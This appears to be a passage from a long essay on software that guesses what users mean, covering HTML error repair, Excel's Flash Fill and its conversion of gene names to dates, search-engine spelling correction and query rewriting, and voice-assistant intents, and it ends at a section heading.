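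Giving both programs the same parsing rules helps, but a document's structure can still change when a program writes the parsed tree out as HTML and parses it again. In WHATWG's example, `<form id="outer"><div></form><form id="inner"><input>`, the first parse assigns the input box to the inner form. The second parse ignores the inner form's tag and assigns the box to the outer form.

This can allow an attack. In another of WHATWG's examples, a page inserts a font name entered by the user into a style sheet. An attacker instead enters text that would end the style sheet and begin a script. The browser treats this as plain text at first, but if the page writes out that part of the tree and parses the result elsewhere, the text can become a real script.

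Allman wrote that Postel had formulated his principle for "an Internet of cooperators", and that being liberal could now contribute to security problems. He thought a program's strictness should depend on what it was reading. Accepting an email line longer than the standard's limit of 998 characters is probably harmless. But digital certificates, which programs use to check identities, usually arrive in an encoding that has only 65 legal characters. Any other character may be a sign of an attack, so the receiver should probably reject the certificate instead of skipping the character. Thomson and Schinazi likewise consider tolerance most harmful when security depends on both sides agreeing on what a message means.

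Allman still did not want to abandon the principle. If every program required field Y to contain zero, version 3 of his imaginary protocol would be nearly impossible to introduce. He concluded that people should apply the principle "in moderation".

### Who pays for strictness

Strictness can also penalize readers for authors' mistakes. When a strict browser refuses to show a malformed page, the reader sees the error message and can do nothing about it. One commenter on a post by van Kesteren (2007) argued that the web had grown because amateurs could publish imperfect pages. He thought growth would have slowed "to a crawl" if a stray `</p>` had produced an error message in Internet Explorer and Netscape. Van Kesteren wished that HTML's error handling were more predictable, but regarded it as an unfortunate product of the web's history.

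The claim about growth is plausible but hard to test. If browsers had been strict from the beginning, authors would have seen the error messages first, when they looked at their own pages, and many might have fixed the markup. The objection to strictness is stronger if browsers become strict later, because many authors have abandoned their pages and will never repair them.

Internet routers faced a similar problem. They use a protocol called BGP to announce available routes to their neighbours, and they may pass on information without checking it. The original rule required a router that received an invalid update to reset its connection with the neighbour that sent it, even though that neighbour might only have passed on another router's error. Thomson and Schinazi report that many routers did not follow this rule. A common alternative was to treat only the affected route as withdrawn. In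 2015 the IETF adopted precise rules based on this practice, much as HTML5's designers had based rules on browsers' existing repairs.

Thomson and Schinazi propose that people actively maintain protocols by correcting ambiguous specifications and fixing faulty programs. They recommend that programs stop with a clear error when they meet a condition the specification doesn't cover, so that somebody notices. They also suggest contacting the developer of a faulty program, since fixing one bug takes less effort than having everyone else work around it. This depends on people being able to update their software, which Thomson and Schinazi acknowledge is not always possible.

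They accept that flexible formats, such as HTML, can help when people write the input. They object to leaving each receiver to improvise repairs, which HTML5 avoids by specifying them. They also think the robustness principle suited the early stages of a system's design, when getting something working mattered more than perfecting the specification. But they warn that tolerance in early programs does the most lasting damage because later programs copy it. Both points seem right, and together they suggest that designers should tolerate early faults only while also recording and fixing them.

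The document was controversial. It replaced a draft that had "Postel was wrong" in its file name. After criticism at an IETF meeting, David Schinazi (2022) announced in *draft-iab-protocol-maintenance-09* that the tone had changed significantly, with more about maintenance and less about Postel's principle. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the Internet's technical design, approved the final version with broad but not unanimous support because of concerns about how widely its advice applied.

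### A shared rule or a better guess

DWIM could ask the programmer to approve a correction. A browser could similarly ask its user, who did not write the page and may not know HTML. The page's author might know the answer but is not there to ask. The browser therefore has to choose a repair itself, and the page will work reliably only if other browsers choose the same one.

A predictable repair of malformed HTML can be more useful than an accurate one. HTML authors can write the mathematical symbol ∉ ("is not an element of") as `&notin;`. If they leave off the semicolon, the HTML standard requires browsers to display "¬in", because `&not` is the code for ¬ and works without a semicolon. Almost anyone who types `&notin` must want ∉, and a browser could easily be programmed to display it. But an author who tested the page in such a browser would see the right symbol and publish the page, while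 readers with other browsers saw the wrong one. Since all conforming browsers show "¬in", the author can see the mistake in any of them and add the semicolon.

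## Excel: Flash Fill and automatic data conversion

Microsoft Excel guesses what its users mean in two different ways. Flash Fill, added in Excel 2013, detects patterns in what a user types. If someone has a column of full names and starts typing surnames in the next column, it offers to complete the rest. The feature won favourable reviews. Excel also automatically converts text that looks like a number or a date. These conversions have damaged lists of genes in thousands of published papers, and by 2020 the committee that names human genes had changed some names to avoid the problem.

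### Showing instead of programming

Flash Fill is a form of programming by example, in which the user shows the computer some results and it infers a procedure that produces them. In the closely related programming by demonstration, the user carries out the steps and the system turns them into a program (Aoki, *A Survey of Demonstrational User Interfaces*). Both are meant for people who have a repetitive task and can't write code.

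David Canfield Smith's Pygmalion (1975) was an early system for programming by demonstration. The user worked through a calculation on particular values by manipulating icons, and Pygmalion recorded the steps so that it could repeat them on other values. It inferred very little. When it reached a case the user had not demonstrated, it prompted the user for instructions.

Allen Cypher's Eager (1991) monitored people's use of HyperCard, an Apple program for making linked cards, for repeated actions. For example, if someone had copied the subject lines of a few messages into a list, Eager displayed a small cat and highlighted in green whatever it predicted the user would click next. The user could keep working to check the predictions, then click the cat to have Eager finish the job.

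In *Demonstrational Interfaces*, Myers and McDaniel describe more than a dozen systems that they and their colleagues built over fifteen years. Some inferred complex behaviour from a few examples. Others required users to specify everything, and the examples mainly helped users understand what they were specifying.

By 2008 no system of this kind had come into wide use. In *Why PBD Systems Fail*, Lau (2008) blamed poor usability, drawing on three systems she had helped build. The basic difficulty was that machine learning programs often learn from hundreds or thousands of examples, but few users will provide more than a handful.

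One of her systems, SMARTedit, learned repetitive text edits by keeping every procedure that fitted the examples so far. A single mistake in an example could leave it with no procedures, and the user had to start again. CoScripter, which replayed tasks on websites, sometimes took a wrong step halfway through and still reported success, and few users were watching closely enough to notice.

Users also had trouble understanding and correcting what the systems had learned. SMARTedit described making text bold as "set the CharWeight to 1", and people who found a wrong step had to give more examples instead of editing it directly. Sheepdog, which learned to configure computers from recordings of experts, was worse because users had to run a procedure to see what it would do. System administrators feared that it might wipe a client's hard disk. Lau pointed out that 99% accuracy would not reassure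 them if the other 1% could be destructive.

Some people found it quicker to do the work by hand. SMARTedit was a separate text editor, and switching to it was not worthwhile for a short edit. Lau based these lessons on user studies and informal feedback, so the obstacles are real, but the evidence doesn't show which mattered most.

### How Flash Fill searches for a program

Flash Fill avoided the last problem by working inside a program that people already had open. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the research behind it. Gulwani had studied online forums where Excel users asked experts for help, and found that the users most often explained what they wanted by giving examples.

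One user wanted to extract the telephone number from rows such as `A FF MARILYN 30'S 865-000-0030 4535871-00 07-07-2009`. An expert's first program took the 12 characters after a square bracket, but this row has no bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen and failed on a row containing the name `GEDA-MARY`. The third looked for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, and it worked on every row. Such exchanges could take days, and Gulwani wanted software to do the expert's work in seconds.

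Gulwani's system searches for a program in a small formal language for manipulating text. A program can copy part of the input, write fixed text, join pieces together, repeat a step, or choose between procedures depending on the input. It identifies the text to copy by where it starts and ends. For example, it can extract `3.6 OZ` from `CAMP DRY DBL NDL 3.6 OZ` by starting just before the first number and stopping at the end of the line. He left out some features of ordinary programming languages because they would have slowed the search.

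Even this language contains an enormous number of programs that fit a single example. To copy `706` from `425-706-7709`, a program could take the second number, the text between the first and last hyphens, or the second-to-last group of letters or digits. The system saves space by storing the ways to describe where the copied text starts separately from the ways to describe where it ends. If there are 20 ways to describe the start and 30 ways to describe the end, it stores 50 descriptions instead of 600 combinations.

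It saves space in a similar way when it divides up the output. There are 2,048 ways to cut the 12 characters of `Lovelace, A.` into consecutive pieces, but only 78 possible pieces, each defined by where it starts and ends. The system works out just once all the ways to produce each piece, and records which pieces can follow one another. Any chain of pieces from the first character to the last is a program that produces the whole output.

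When the user gives a second example, the system keeps only the programs that fit both. If no single program fits all the examples, the system sorts the examples into groups and looks for a test that separates them, such as whether a date contains slashes, dots or hyphens.

The system can also detect some mistakes in the user's examples. In one trial, a user typed `Kimberley, J.` as the result for "Kimberly Jones". No test could separate this example from the other two, so the system set it aside, learned from the others and suggested `Kimberly, J.` as a correction. In SMARTedit, a mistake like this could have ended the session.

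### What "Lovelace, A." leaves open

Suppose a user has a column of names and types `Lovelace, A.` beside "Ada Lovelace". Here are three of the many programs that fit:

| Program | Ada Lovelace | Alan Turing | Grace Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write "Lovelace, A." | Lovelace, A. | Lovelace, A. | Lovelace, A. |
| Copy the last word and add ", A." | Lovelace, A. | Turing, A. | Hopper, A. |
| Copy the last word and add a comma, the first initial and a full stop | Lovelace, A. | Turing, A. | Hopper, G. |

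If the user adds `Turing, A.` as a second example, the system can discard the program that always writes "Lovelace". The two remaining programs, one that extracts the initial and one that always writes "A", both give the right result for Turing. A third example, `Hopper, G.`, would rule out the one that always writes "A".

Until then the system has to rank the programs, and Gulwani favours simple and general ones. He ranks a position described by a pattern, such as "before the first number", above one counted in characters. He also ranks copied text above fixed text, on the grounds that a constant in the output is unlikely to occur in the input as well. This rule favours copying the initial. However, he also ranks programs with fewer pieces higher, and ", A." is one fixed piece, whereas the version with the initial needs three. Gulwani does not explain how to settle such a conflict, and he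 calls some of his choices subjective.

The other rows can show whether the choice matters. Gulwani's prototype ran all the remaining programs on every row. If their results differed, as they would on "Grace Hopper", it filled in the highest-ranked program's result and highlighted the cell. The user could then pick another result or type the right one, which became a new example. If every first name in the column began with A, the ambiguity would be harmless and the user would not have to think about it.

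Gulwani tried the prototype on more than 100 problems from the forums and from Microsoft's Excel team. It took less than a tenth of a second on average. Most problems needed only one round if the user began with an example of each format in the data, and none needed more than four rounds. The prototype could not turn a date into a day of the week, because that requires knowledge of the calendar that is not in the text. These tests measured whether the system could find a suitable program, but they did not measure whether ordinary users would notice if it chose an unsuitable one.

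Users might not notice when a program is wrong, since it can give the right results for the wrong reason. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web pages with the number of visits to each, and wanted to count only those in his `pictures` directory. The prototype filled the column correctly, but Gulwani found that the program was counting slashes, because all the picture pages in the list had six in their addresses and the others had fewer. On another list, it would have left out a page at the top level of the `pictures` directory, because the address would have only five slashes.

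### Asking about the disagreement

In Excel 2013, Flash Fill could show its proposed results in grey as the user typed, and the user pressed Enter to accept them. A preview helps most when the whole column fits on the screen. The Excel author John Walkenbach warned that Flash Fill could produce "lots of bad data", because most results would be fine and users might miss the bad ones unless they checked very carefully.

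*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) quotes this warning and tests two ways of drawing attention to the exceptions, using a related system that extracts tables from text files. In one version, participants could read the inferred program in English and replace parts of it with alternatives. In the other, the system looked for a place where the likely programs gave different results and asked participants which was right, for instance whether an author's name should be "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards".

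Twenty-nine people completed three tasks, one with each version and one with a basic interface that had neither aid. The researchers counted errors at points they had chosen in advance because the data there was easy to misread. People made fewer errors with the questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01), and took no longer. They also made fewer when they could read the program, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06). The researchers called this second result significant, although it falls just short of the usual threshold of 0.05.

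On a seven-point scale, participants rated the usefulness of the questions at 5.4 and the readable program at 4.2. When the questions were available, 27 of the 29 participants used them. Only 13 opened the program, and most of those did not report trying the alternatives, although many participants had years of programming experience. Mayer and colleagues had expected more interest in the program because users of earlier systems had asked to see the programs.

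The results need some caution because more than 50 other people started the study but dropped out. The error counts include any tasks these people finished, but some of the other comparisons do not. Still, the preference for questions makes sense. Users of Codd's database system, Rendezvous, had struggled to compare a restated question with the one they had asked, whereas someone choosing between "D. Richards" and "C. D. Richards" only has to look at the page.

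Language models can now write such programs in general-purpose languages, which removes the limits of Gulwani's small language. A model can convert a date to a weekday, and it may recognise "Ada Lovelace" as a name and so expect an initial. In *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) found that pretrained models did poorly on problems involving lists, text and graphics, but did much better after further training on similar problems. Models have improved a great deal since then and can make better guesses about the "A", but two examples that fit both readings still don't prove which one the user meant.

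### A gene called SEPT2

Biologists refer to genes by short symbols, such as SEPT2 for septin 2 and MARCH1 for a name that begins "membrane-associated ring finger". With its default settings, Excel changes these symbols to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar when a biologist types them in or opens a text file that contains them. It can also treat a laboratory identifier such as `2310009E13` as a number in scientific notation, where the E means "times ten to the power of".

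Zeeberg, Riss and colleagues reported the problem in *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004) after finding that some gene names in their data had changed. They counted at least 30 names that Excel turned into dates, and warned that users could not recover the originals. Excel stores a date as a count of days since the start of 1900, so the cell no longer contains the text. Users cannot always infer the name from the date either, because "Mar-01" may once have been the name of either of two genes, MARCH1 or MARC1, according to *Gene Updater*, an article about a tool for repairing these errors.

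Researchers often publish such lists as Excel files attached to their papers, and other researchers reuse them. Two surveys measured how many of these papers had errors:

| | 2016 survey | 2021 survey |
|---|---:|---:|
| Years of publication covered | 2005–2015 | 2014–2020 |
| Papers with gene lists in Excel | 3,597 | 11,117 |
| Papers with at least one conversion error | 704 | 3,436 |
| Share affected | 19.6% | 30.9% |

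For *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) downloaded the Excel files from 18 journals. Their software treated a column as a gene list if its first 20 rows contained at least five known gene symbols, then searched the whole column for dates and converted numbers. They opened every suspect file to check it. A paper counted as affected if it had at least one damaged name, so the percentages are shares of papers and do not mean that Excel corrupted a fifth of all gene names.

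Of the 987 damaged files, 166 had no other information, such as a database number or chromosome position, that would let a reader infer the missing names. Ziemann and colleagues also found errors in the first few rows of several files, which suggests that nobody had looked at those files properly before publication.

In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) examined whether the publicity had helped. They searched open-access genomics articles from a much wider range of journals and again checked the suspect files by hand. The share of affected papers stayed between 28% and 33% every year from 2014 to 2020, so the 2016 survey does not seem to have reduced it.

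The higher figure in the later survey does not show that the problem had grown, because the methods differed. The later survey covered more journals, and its newer software also detected gene names that had become five-digit numbers. If someone reformats a converted date as text or a number, Excel shows the date as a count of days, so 2 September 2006 becomes 38962. These numbers accounted for about 16% of the damaged files that the researchers classified. Leaving out those files would lower the overall rate to roughly 26%, so the difference in journals presumably explains much of the remaining gap.

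How Excel converts text also depends on the computer's language settings. The survey found the gene AGO2 converted to August, probably on computers set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese, and TAMM41 apparently converted to January, which is *tammikuu* in Finnish. Biologists also couldn't assume that other spreadsheet programs would keep behaving the same way. In 2016, Google Sheets left gene names alone and LibreOffice converted them, but by 2021 Abeysooriya and colleagues found that Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not.

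### Changing the genes, then the program

Human gene names changed before Excel did. In 2020 the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC), which approves the names, published new guidelines, and HGNC's *Summer newsletter 2020* (2020) announced them with the promise "no more dates". Like the programmers who worked around faulty TLS servers, the committee adapted to software it could not change. It renamed 27 genes, according to Progress Educational Trust, a charity that reports on genetics. SEPT1 became SEPTIN1, and MARCH1 became MARCHF1.

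Renaming could not repair files already in circulation, and it did not cover every species. In the 2021 survey, the researchers ran the gene names of many animals, plants, fungi and other organisms through Excel, which converted 1,544 of them to dates. *Gene Updater* reported that 50 to 100 research articles a month still had such errors in 2022.

In July 2022, 18 years after the first report about genes, Microsoft introduced settings to turn off the conversions, initially only for Windows (Fifadra, 2022, *Control data conversions in Excel*). An improved version for Windows and Mac followed in October 2023 (Fifadra, 2023, *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*). Users can stop Excel from turning strings of letters and digits into dates, removing zeros from the front of numbers, shortening long numbers, or treating an E as scientific notation. They can also have Excel warn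 them before it converts data in a text file, with the option of opening the file unchanged.

The settings don't apply while a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, is running. According to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, turning off date conversion protects `JAN1` but may not protect `JAN-1`. Several people commented below the 2023 announcement that Excel still converted their data with every automatic conversion turned off. We can't tell from their comments how often this happens, and some are about how Excel displays long numbers, not changes to the stored values.

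The bigger limitation may be that Microsoft kept conversion on by default. To benefit from the settings, a biologist has to know about the problem before opening the file. Even then, a colleague who receives the intact text file may open it in Excel with the default settings and save the converted data.

### Why one guess does more damage

Excel converts `SEPT2` to a date based only on the text in that cell. This is a reasonable guess in general, because most people who type something like that may well want a date. But a person who saw BRCA1 and TP53 in the neighbouring cells would realise that the column contained genes. Flash Fill has better evidence because the user has given it an example of the result they want, which it can compare with the rest of the row.

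Flash Fill's preview also lets the user reject the changes before Excel makes them. By default, Excel converts entries to dates without a preview. Someone who types SEPT2 and looks at the cell will see 2-Sep, but someone who opens a file of 20,000 genes sees only the first few dozen rows and has no reason to search the others for dates. Errors in a long column completed by Flash Fill can go unnoticed for the same reason, which was Walkenbach's concern.

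Flash Fill and date conversion differ most clearly in what they do to the original data. Flash Fill writes its results in a new column and leaves the full names in place, so a user who later finds `Hopper, A.` can check the original and correct the error. Date conversion replaces the gene name itself. The text file on disk stays intact until somebody saves over it, but after that the name may be lost. A program should be much surer of the user's intent before making a change that can't be undone, yet Excel converts the name without asking.

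There isn't enough evidence to conclude that Flash Fill makes fewer mistakes than automatic data conversion. The surveys could find damaged gene names automatically because a date stands out in a list of genes, but a wrong initial from Flash Fill looks like any other initial. Nobody seems to have searched published spreadsheets for Flash Fill's errors.

Excel could have kept converting entries to dates and done much less harm if it had also stored the typed text. A biologist who discovered the error years later could then have restored SEPT2, even without having known beforehand that there was a setting to change.

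## Web search: correcting and rewriting queries

A search engine that misreads a query usually does much less damage than Excel does when it turns a gene name into a date. The user's data doesn't change, and they can get the search they meant with a click or a few keystrokes. Under Horvitz's formula, a program whose mistakes do so little harm can act on fairly uncertain guesses.

Search companies also had a strong reason to guess what users meant. In *Spelling correction as an iterative process that exploits the collective knowledge*, Cucerzan and Brill (2004) estimated that roughly 10–15% of queries contained errors, well above the rate in word processing. The average query had fewer than three words, which gives a program little context but also few words to correct, and many people type exactly the same queries.

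Search engines could also learn from their logs. Someone who gets poor results for a misspelled query often retypes it correctly, so the log records the error followed by the correction. A popular search engine has queries from millions of people, far more than the 111 questions LUNAR's designers had from their conference. According to Google Guide, the engineer Noam Shazeer spent his first few months at Google building a spelling system based on what other users had entered.

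### What people want from a search

Correcting the spelling of a query does not reveal its purpose. Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) divided queries into three classes. A navigational query, such as `compaq`, comes from someone who wants to reach a particular site. An informational query, such as `normocytic anemia`, comes from someone who wants to read about a subject. A transactional query comes from someone who wants to do something on the web, such as shop or download a song.

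Broder did most of this work at AltaVista, then a leading search engine, and estimated the size of each class in two ways. From June to November 2001, he used a pop-up window to ask random users what they were trying to do, and 3,190 gave valid answers. He also took 1,000 queries from a day's log, removed those that were sexual or not in English, and classified the first 400 that remained.

| Type of query | User survey | Query log |
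|---|---:|---:|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

The survey had no simple question that separated informational from transactional queries, so Broder estimated the share of each from a sample of 200 queries and the users' descriptions of what they wanted.

Neither set of figures is very reliable. Only about 10% of users answered the pop-up, and they weren't typical, since fewer than 1% of their queries were sexual, compared with about 12% in the log. For the log, Broder had only the queries, and he called inferring intent from them "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". Still, fewer than half of the queries were informational by either method, although earlier retrieval research had assumed that everyone was looking for information.

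These classes of query call for different results. Somebody who types `compaq` probably wants the company's home page, not a page that mentions Compaq fifty times. Search engines of the mid-1990s mostly compared the query with the words on each page, which suited informational queries. From about 1998, engines also used the links between pages, the wording of those links and the results people clicked. Google's company blog is named the Keyword, but according to a Google help page, a search for `the google blog` finds it because other sites use those words when they link to it.

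A results page can also serve several purposes at once. For the query `San Francisco`, Broder expected newer engines to offer hotel reservations, a map and the weather together. DWIM had to choose one correction before the program could continue, but a search engine can show several interpretations and let the user pick.

### The noisy-channel model

The standard approach to spelling correction treats a typed word as a message that noise has garbled. Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, assumed that typists know which word they want and that noise enters on the way to the keyboard. For each word that a Unix spelling checker rejected, their program listed possible corrections and sorted them by probability. They had introduced the approach a year earlier with Kernighan in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church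 and Gale, 1990).

The program needs the probability that the user wanted a candidate *c*, given what they typed. Bayes' rule expresses this through quantities that are easier to estimate:

P(*c* | typed) = P(typed | *c*) × P(*c*) ÷ P(typed)

The last term, P(typed), is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect which one wins. The program can ignore it and choose the candidate with the largest value of:

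P(typed | *c*) × P(*c*)

The first factor, the error model, is the probability that someone who wants *c* would type what this user typed. The second, the language model, is the probability that someone wants *c* in the first place. Interlisp's closeness score was a crude error model, and Interlisp had no equivalent of the language model.

Suppose someone types `pitsa recipe`. "Pitta" differs from "pitsa" by one letter and "pizza" by two, so Interlisp's score would favour pitta. But far more people look for pizza recipes. Here are some invented figures:

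| | pitta recipe | pizza recipe |
|---|---:|---:|
| People who want it, per billion searches | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of them who type `pitsa recipe` | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Searches for `pitsa recipe` that result | 10 | 50 |

Someone who wants pizza is ten times less likely to make this error than someone who wants the other candidate, but fifty times as many people want pizza. If these are the only two candidates, pizza is the right correction five times out of six.

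The same arithmetic can lead a search engine to replace a correct query. Google Guide describes a search for a web designer named Mistrale, to which Google responded "Did you mean: Mistral". Suppose 100,000 people search for the mistral, a wind in southern France, and one in 1,000 of them adds an *e* by mistake, producing 100 searches for `mistrale`. If another 20 people want the designer and all spell the name correctly, the wind is still the better guess, by 100 to 20, although it is wrong for everyone looking for the designer.

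### Learning from other people's misspellings

To use the formula, a program needs an estimate of how likely each query is. A dictionary won't supply one, because people search for names that no dictionary contains, such as "shrek" and "nsync" in 2004. Cucerzan and Brill cite "sad tomatoes", which makes little sense as an English phrase but was the name of a band.

They also could not treat every common query as correct, because the misspelling `britny spears` was much more common than the correctly spelled `bayesian nets`. Comparing a query with similar ones did help. In one log, 4,834 people had typed `albert einstein`, 525 `albert einstien` and 149 `albert einstine`, followed by a long tail of rarer spellings. The correct spelling was the most common, and small errors were generally more common than large ones.

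Cucerzan and Brill used this pattern to correct bad misspellings in stages, with other people's misspellings as the intermediate steps. Given `anol scwartegger`, their program looked for a similar but more frequent string and found `arnold schwartnegger`. It then found `arnold schwarznegger` and finally `arnold schwarzenegger`, where it stopped because no similar string was more likely.

The program also considered neighbouring words, so `power crd` became "power cord" while `video crd` became "video card". It could change correctly spelled words too, turning `golf war` into "gulf war". This was risky, because `log wood` is only two letters away from the more popular "dog food". The researchers therefore did not let the program change two adjacent known words at once.

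They tested it on 1,044 queries that two people had checked by hand. It gave the expected correction for 67% of the 180 misspelled queries. This fell to 53% without the logs and to 61% without the dictionary, so the logs contributed more.

However, the program also suggested changes to 131 of the 864 queries that both checkers considered valid. Since most queries are valid, these unwanted suggestions made up 46% of the total. Cucerzan and Brill considered many of them reasonable. They had deliberately favoured catching misspellings, and expected a finished product to have another component for deciding when to show a suggestion. When they trained the program on three or four months of logs instead of two, it corrected more misspellings but also changed more valid queries, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

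The checkers could only guess what each user had meant, so for a second test the researchers looked for pairs of similar queries that the same person had typed one after the other, such as `audio flie` and `audio file`. On these the program agreed with the checkers 73% of the time, compared with 45% without the logs. It still made some odd errors, such as proposing "pirate" for "porat" in `chinese porat also called xiamen`, where the user wanted "port".

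Google's corrector also once worked in small steps, trying letters from neighbouring keys until it reached a popular term. In a later blog post, Google described replacing this method with a neural network of more than 680 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The network uses the whole query, so it can correct `average home coast` to "average home cost" even though "coast" is a word. It runs in under two milliseconds.

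### "Did you mean" and "Showing results for"

A search engine can suggest a likely correction or apply it automatically. If its software's confidence in the correction is fairly high, Google searches for what the user typed and offers the correction as a "Did you mean" link. If the confidence is very high, Google searches for the correction instead, displays "Showing results for", and links back to the original query.

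Suppose a correction is 90% likely to be right. Out of 100 users, 90 would have to click a "Did you mean" suggestion to get what they want, but only 10 would have to click if Google corrected the query automatically. If only the number of clicks mattered, Google should correct automatically whenever a correction is more likely to be right than wrong.

Cutts, who worked on Google's search quality, explained in *Should we expect more spelling corrections in search results?* that some users never noticed the "Did you mean" link, though many others clicked it. In January 2009, Google began showing results for both the corrected and the original spelling by default. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Enhanced "Did You Mean" Now Default* (2009), a search for `matt cuttz` showed two results for the correct spelling, followed by results for what the user had typed.

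Users can overlook the link back to their original query just as easily. Someone who wants the designer Mistrale and gets pages about a wind will see that something is wrong, but a less obvious replacement may go unnoticed. One of the valid queries in Cucerzan and Brill's test asked about a Kawasaki motorcycle, the ZX6E, and their program suggested the more popular ZX6R. If an engine made that change automatically, the user would get pages about a very similar motorcycle. This is a good reason to require more than an even chance of being right before correcting a query automatically.

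### Changing words that the user spelled correctly

By 2011 Google was doing more than correcting spelling. Anderson (2011) listed the other changes in *Search using your terms, verbatim*, a post on Google's search blog. A search for `automotive` could match "car", one for `run` could match "running", and one for `flower shops` could find pages about floral delivery. In `the scarecrow circa 1963`, Google could treat "circa" as optional. It also personalised results using the sites someone had visited before.

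Designers can write such rules by hand or derive them from search logs. If people who search for `auto insurance` often try `car insurance` next, the two phrases may be interchangeable. Popular queries follow all sorts of searches by chance, so the program has to check whether the second query follows the first more often than its general popularity would predict. Even then, the two queries may be related without being interchangeable. For example, people who have just searched for flights often search for hotels.

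These substitutions help only with words and phrases that enough people have used before. In 2015 Google disclosed that it used a machine learning system called RankBrain to help with unfamiliar queries. RankBrain represents words and phrases as lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings, so it can relate a new query to ones the search engine already handles well.

In 2019 Google added BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words around it, to its search engine. Google's example was a query about whether a Brazilian traveller to the USA needs a visa. Earlier software had given too little weight to "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil. Both systems can change the results without producing a corrected query that the user could inspect.

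Google partly explains its results. Its help page describes a panel that users can open for an individual result, which shows which of their search words appear on the page and whether it contains related terms. For example, a result for `jogging shoes` may use "running" throughout and never mention jogging. Users can't use the panel to find out about a page that the engine ranked too low for them to see.

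### One question, many searches

Search engines now use language models to write additional queries. In 2025, Google launched AI Mode across the United States to give written answers to people's questions. Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode’s Query Fan-Out Technique* reported that AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and searches for them simultaneously. Google's *AI features and your website* says that AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results, may use the same technique.

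In a guide for website owners announced in May, Google (2026) gives the example of someone asking `how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds`. The model might search for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn". The person did not say whether they were willing to use chemicals. Because the model searches for both possibilities, it doesn't have to choose between them at this stage.

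AI Mode still has to combine what it finds into one answer, so the model also determines how much space each approach gets. An ordinary results page might list an article on herbicides above one on weeding by hand, but the reader would choose between them. A gardener who never saw the extra queries may not realise that the model has filled in a preference they didn't express.

Longer questions should reduce this kind of guessing. Search Engine Journal reported, from an interview with Google's Nikola Todorovic, that longer prompts were bringing new traffic to search. Someone who writes that they have a dog and want to avoid weedkiller has stated what the search engine would otherwise have to guess. AI Mode can also draw on a user's earlier searches and Maps activity, as well as Gmail and Google Photos if they connect them. This may save the dog owner from mentioning the dog again, but two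 people can then ask the same question and get different answers for reasons that are hard to trace.

### Asking for a literal search

For years, Google users could put a plus sign before a word to make the search engine match it exactly. Google removed this operator in October 2011. Anderson wrote that people had used it in less than half a percent of searches, and wrongly in two-thirds of those. By those figures, people used it correctly in fewer than one search in 600.

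According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Literally Replaces + Operator With Verbatim Tool* (2011), Google also wanted the plus sign for searches connected with Google+, its new social network. Both explanations could be true, since a rarely used operator would have been easy to give up.

Google told people to put quotation marks around single words instead. But many users asked for a more deliberate way to search for their exact terms, and on 15 November Google introduced Verbatim. This setting turns off spelling correction, personalisation, synonyms and the other changes on Anderson's list. It applies to the whole query, not just to words in quotation marks.

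Google's Verbatim option still exists but may be hard to find. RBA's *Selected Google Commands*, an independent guide, places it in a menu under "Tools". Google's help page on refining searches doesn't mention it, but does list quotation marks, a minus sign to exclude a word, `site:` to search a single website, and a "Web" filter that shows text links.

RBA also warns that Google sometimes ignores quotation marks. Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes* (2022) maintains that a quoted search returns only pages with the exact words, but lists reasons the quotation marks can seem to be ignored. The words may be in an image description, which readers don't normally see, or the page may have changed since Google last copied it. Google also treats some punctuation as spaces, and quotation marks don't affect the local listings that appear with a map. These reasons may explain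 some of the complaints, but probably not all.

Google's help page for AI Mode describes no equivalent of Verbatim. It recommends asking several versions of a question to get the best answers.

### The person with an unusual need

Search companies can defend their guesses by pointing to how users respond. If nearly everyone who sees a correction accepts it, the correction seems to be good. When people type identical words and the engine knows nothing else about them, favouring the more common meaning also helps the most people.

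Clicks are weak evidence about everyone else, though. Cucerzan and Brill called them a crude measure because they cover only the corrections that a particular program has offered, not those it missed. People also tend to click on results near the top, so their clicks partly reflect the engine's ranking. Someone who wants an obscure page, doesn't find it and gives up may not click on anything.

An overall success rate can hide such failures. In the `mistrale` example, replacing the query automatically would help 100 people and hinder 20. A company that judged the change by that rate would keep it, even if none of the 20 ever found the designer. Cutts said that Google tries to work out over time when an apparent misspelling is correct, but collecting enough evidence will take longer for rarer names.

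The engine can do better if the user supplies more context. Adding `web designer` to the name should make the wind a much less likely meaning. Keeping a few results for the original spelling on the page, as Google did in 2009, would also help, with little inconvenience to most users.

The case for guessing also assumes that a wrong guess wastes only a click, which is true of a search for a pizza recipe but not of every search. If a nurse looks up the dose of a rarely used drug and the engine substitutes a common drug with a similar name, a patient may get the wrong dose unless the nurse notices. Verbatim would prevent the substitution, but the nurse would have to suspect a problem before searching.

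## Voice assistants before large language models: intents and slots

A search engine can show several kinds of result on one page when a query is ambiguous, but a voice assistant often has to act on a single reading because it has no screen or its user is too busy driving or cooking to look at one. The designers of Apple's Siri (2011), Amazon's Alexa (2014) and Google Assistant (2016) made it easier to choose a reading by listing in advance what users might want. The assistant then treated almost every request as one item on the list.

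*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Alexa used intents and slots. An intent is something a user can ask for, such as setting an alarm, and its slots hold the details needed, such as the time. The paper compares an intent to a function in a program and its slots to the function's parameters. Google and Microsoft had released similar toolkits by then. Apple has published less about how Siri works, but the toolkit it gave app developers in 2016 also used intents with parameters.

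### "Wake me at seven on weekdays"

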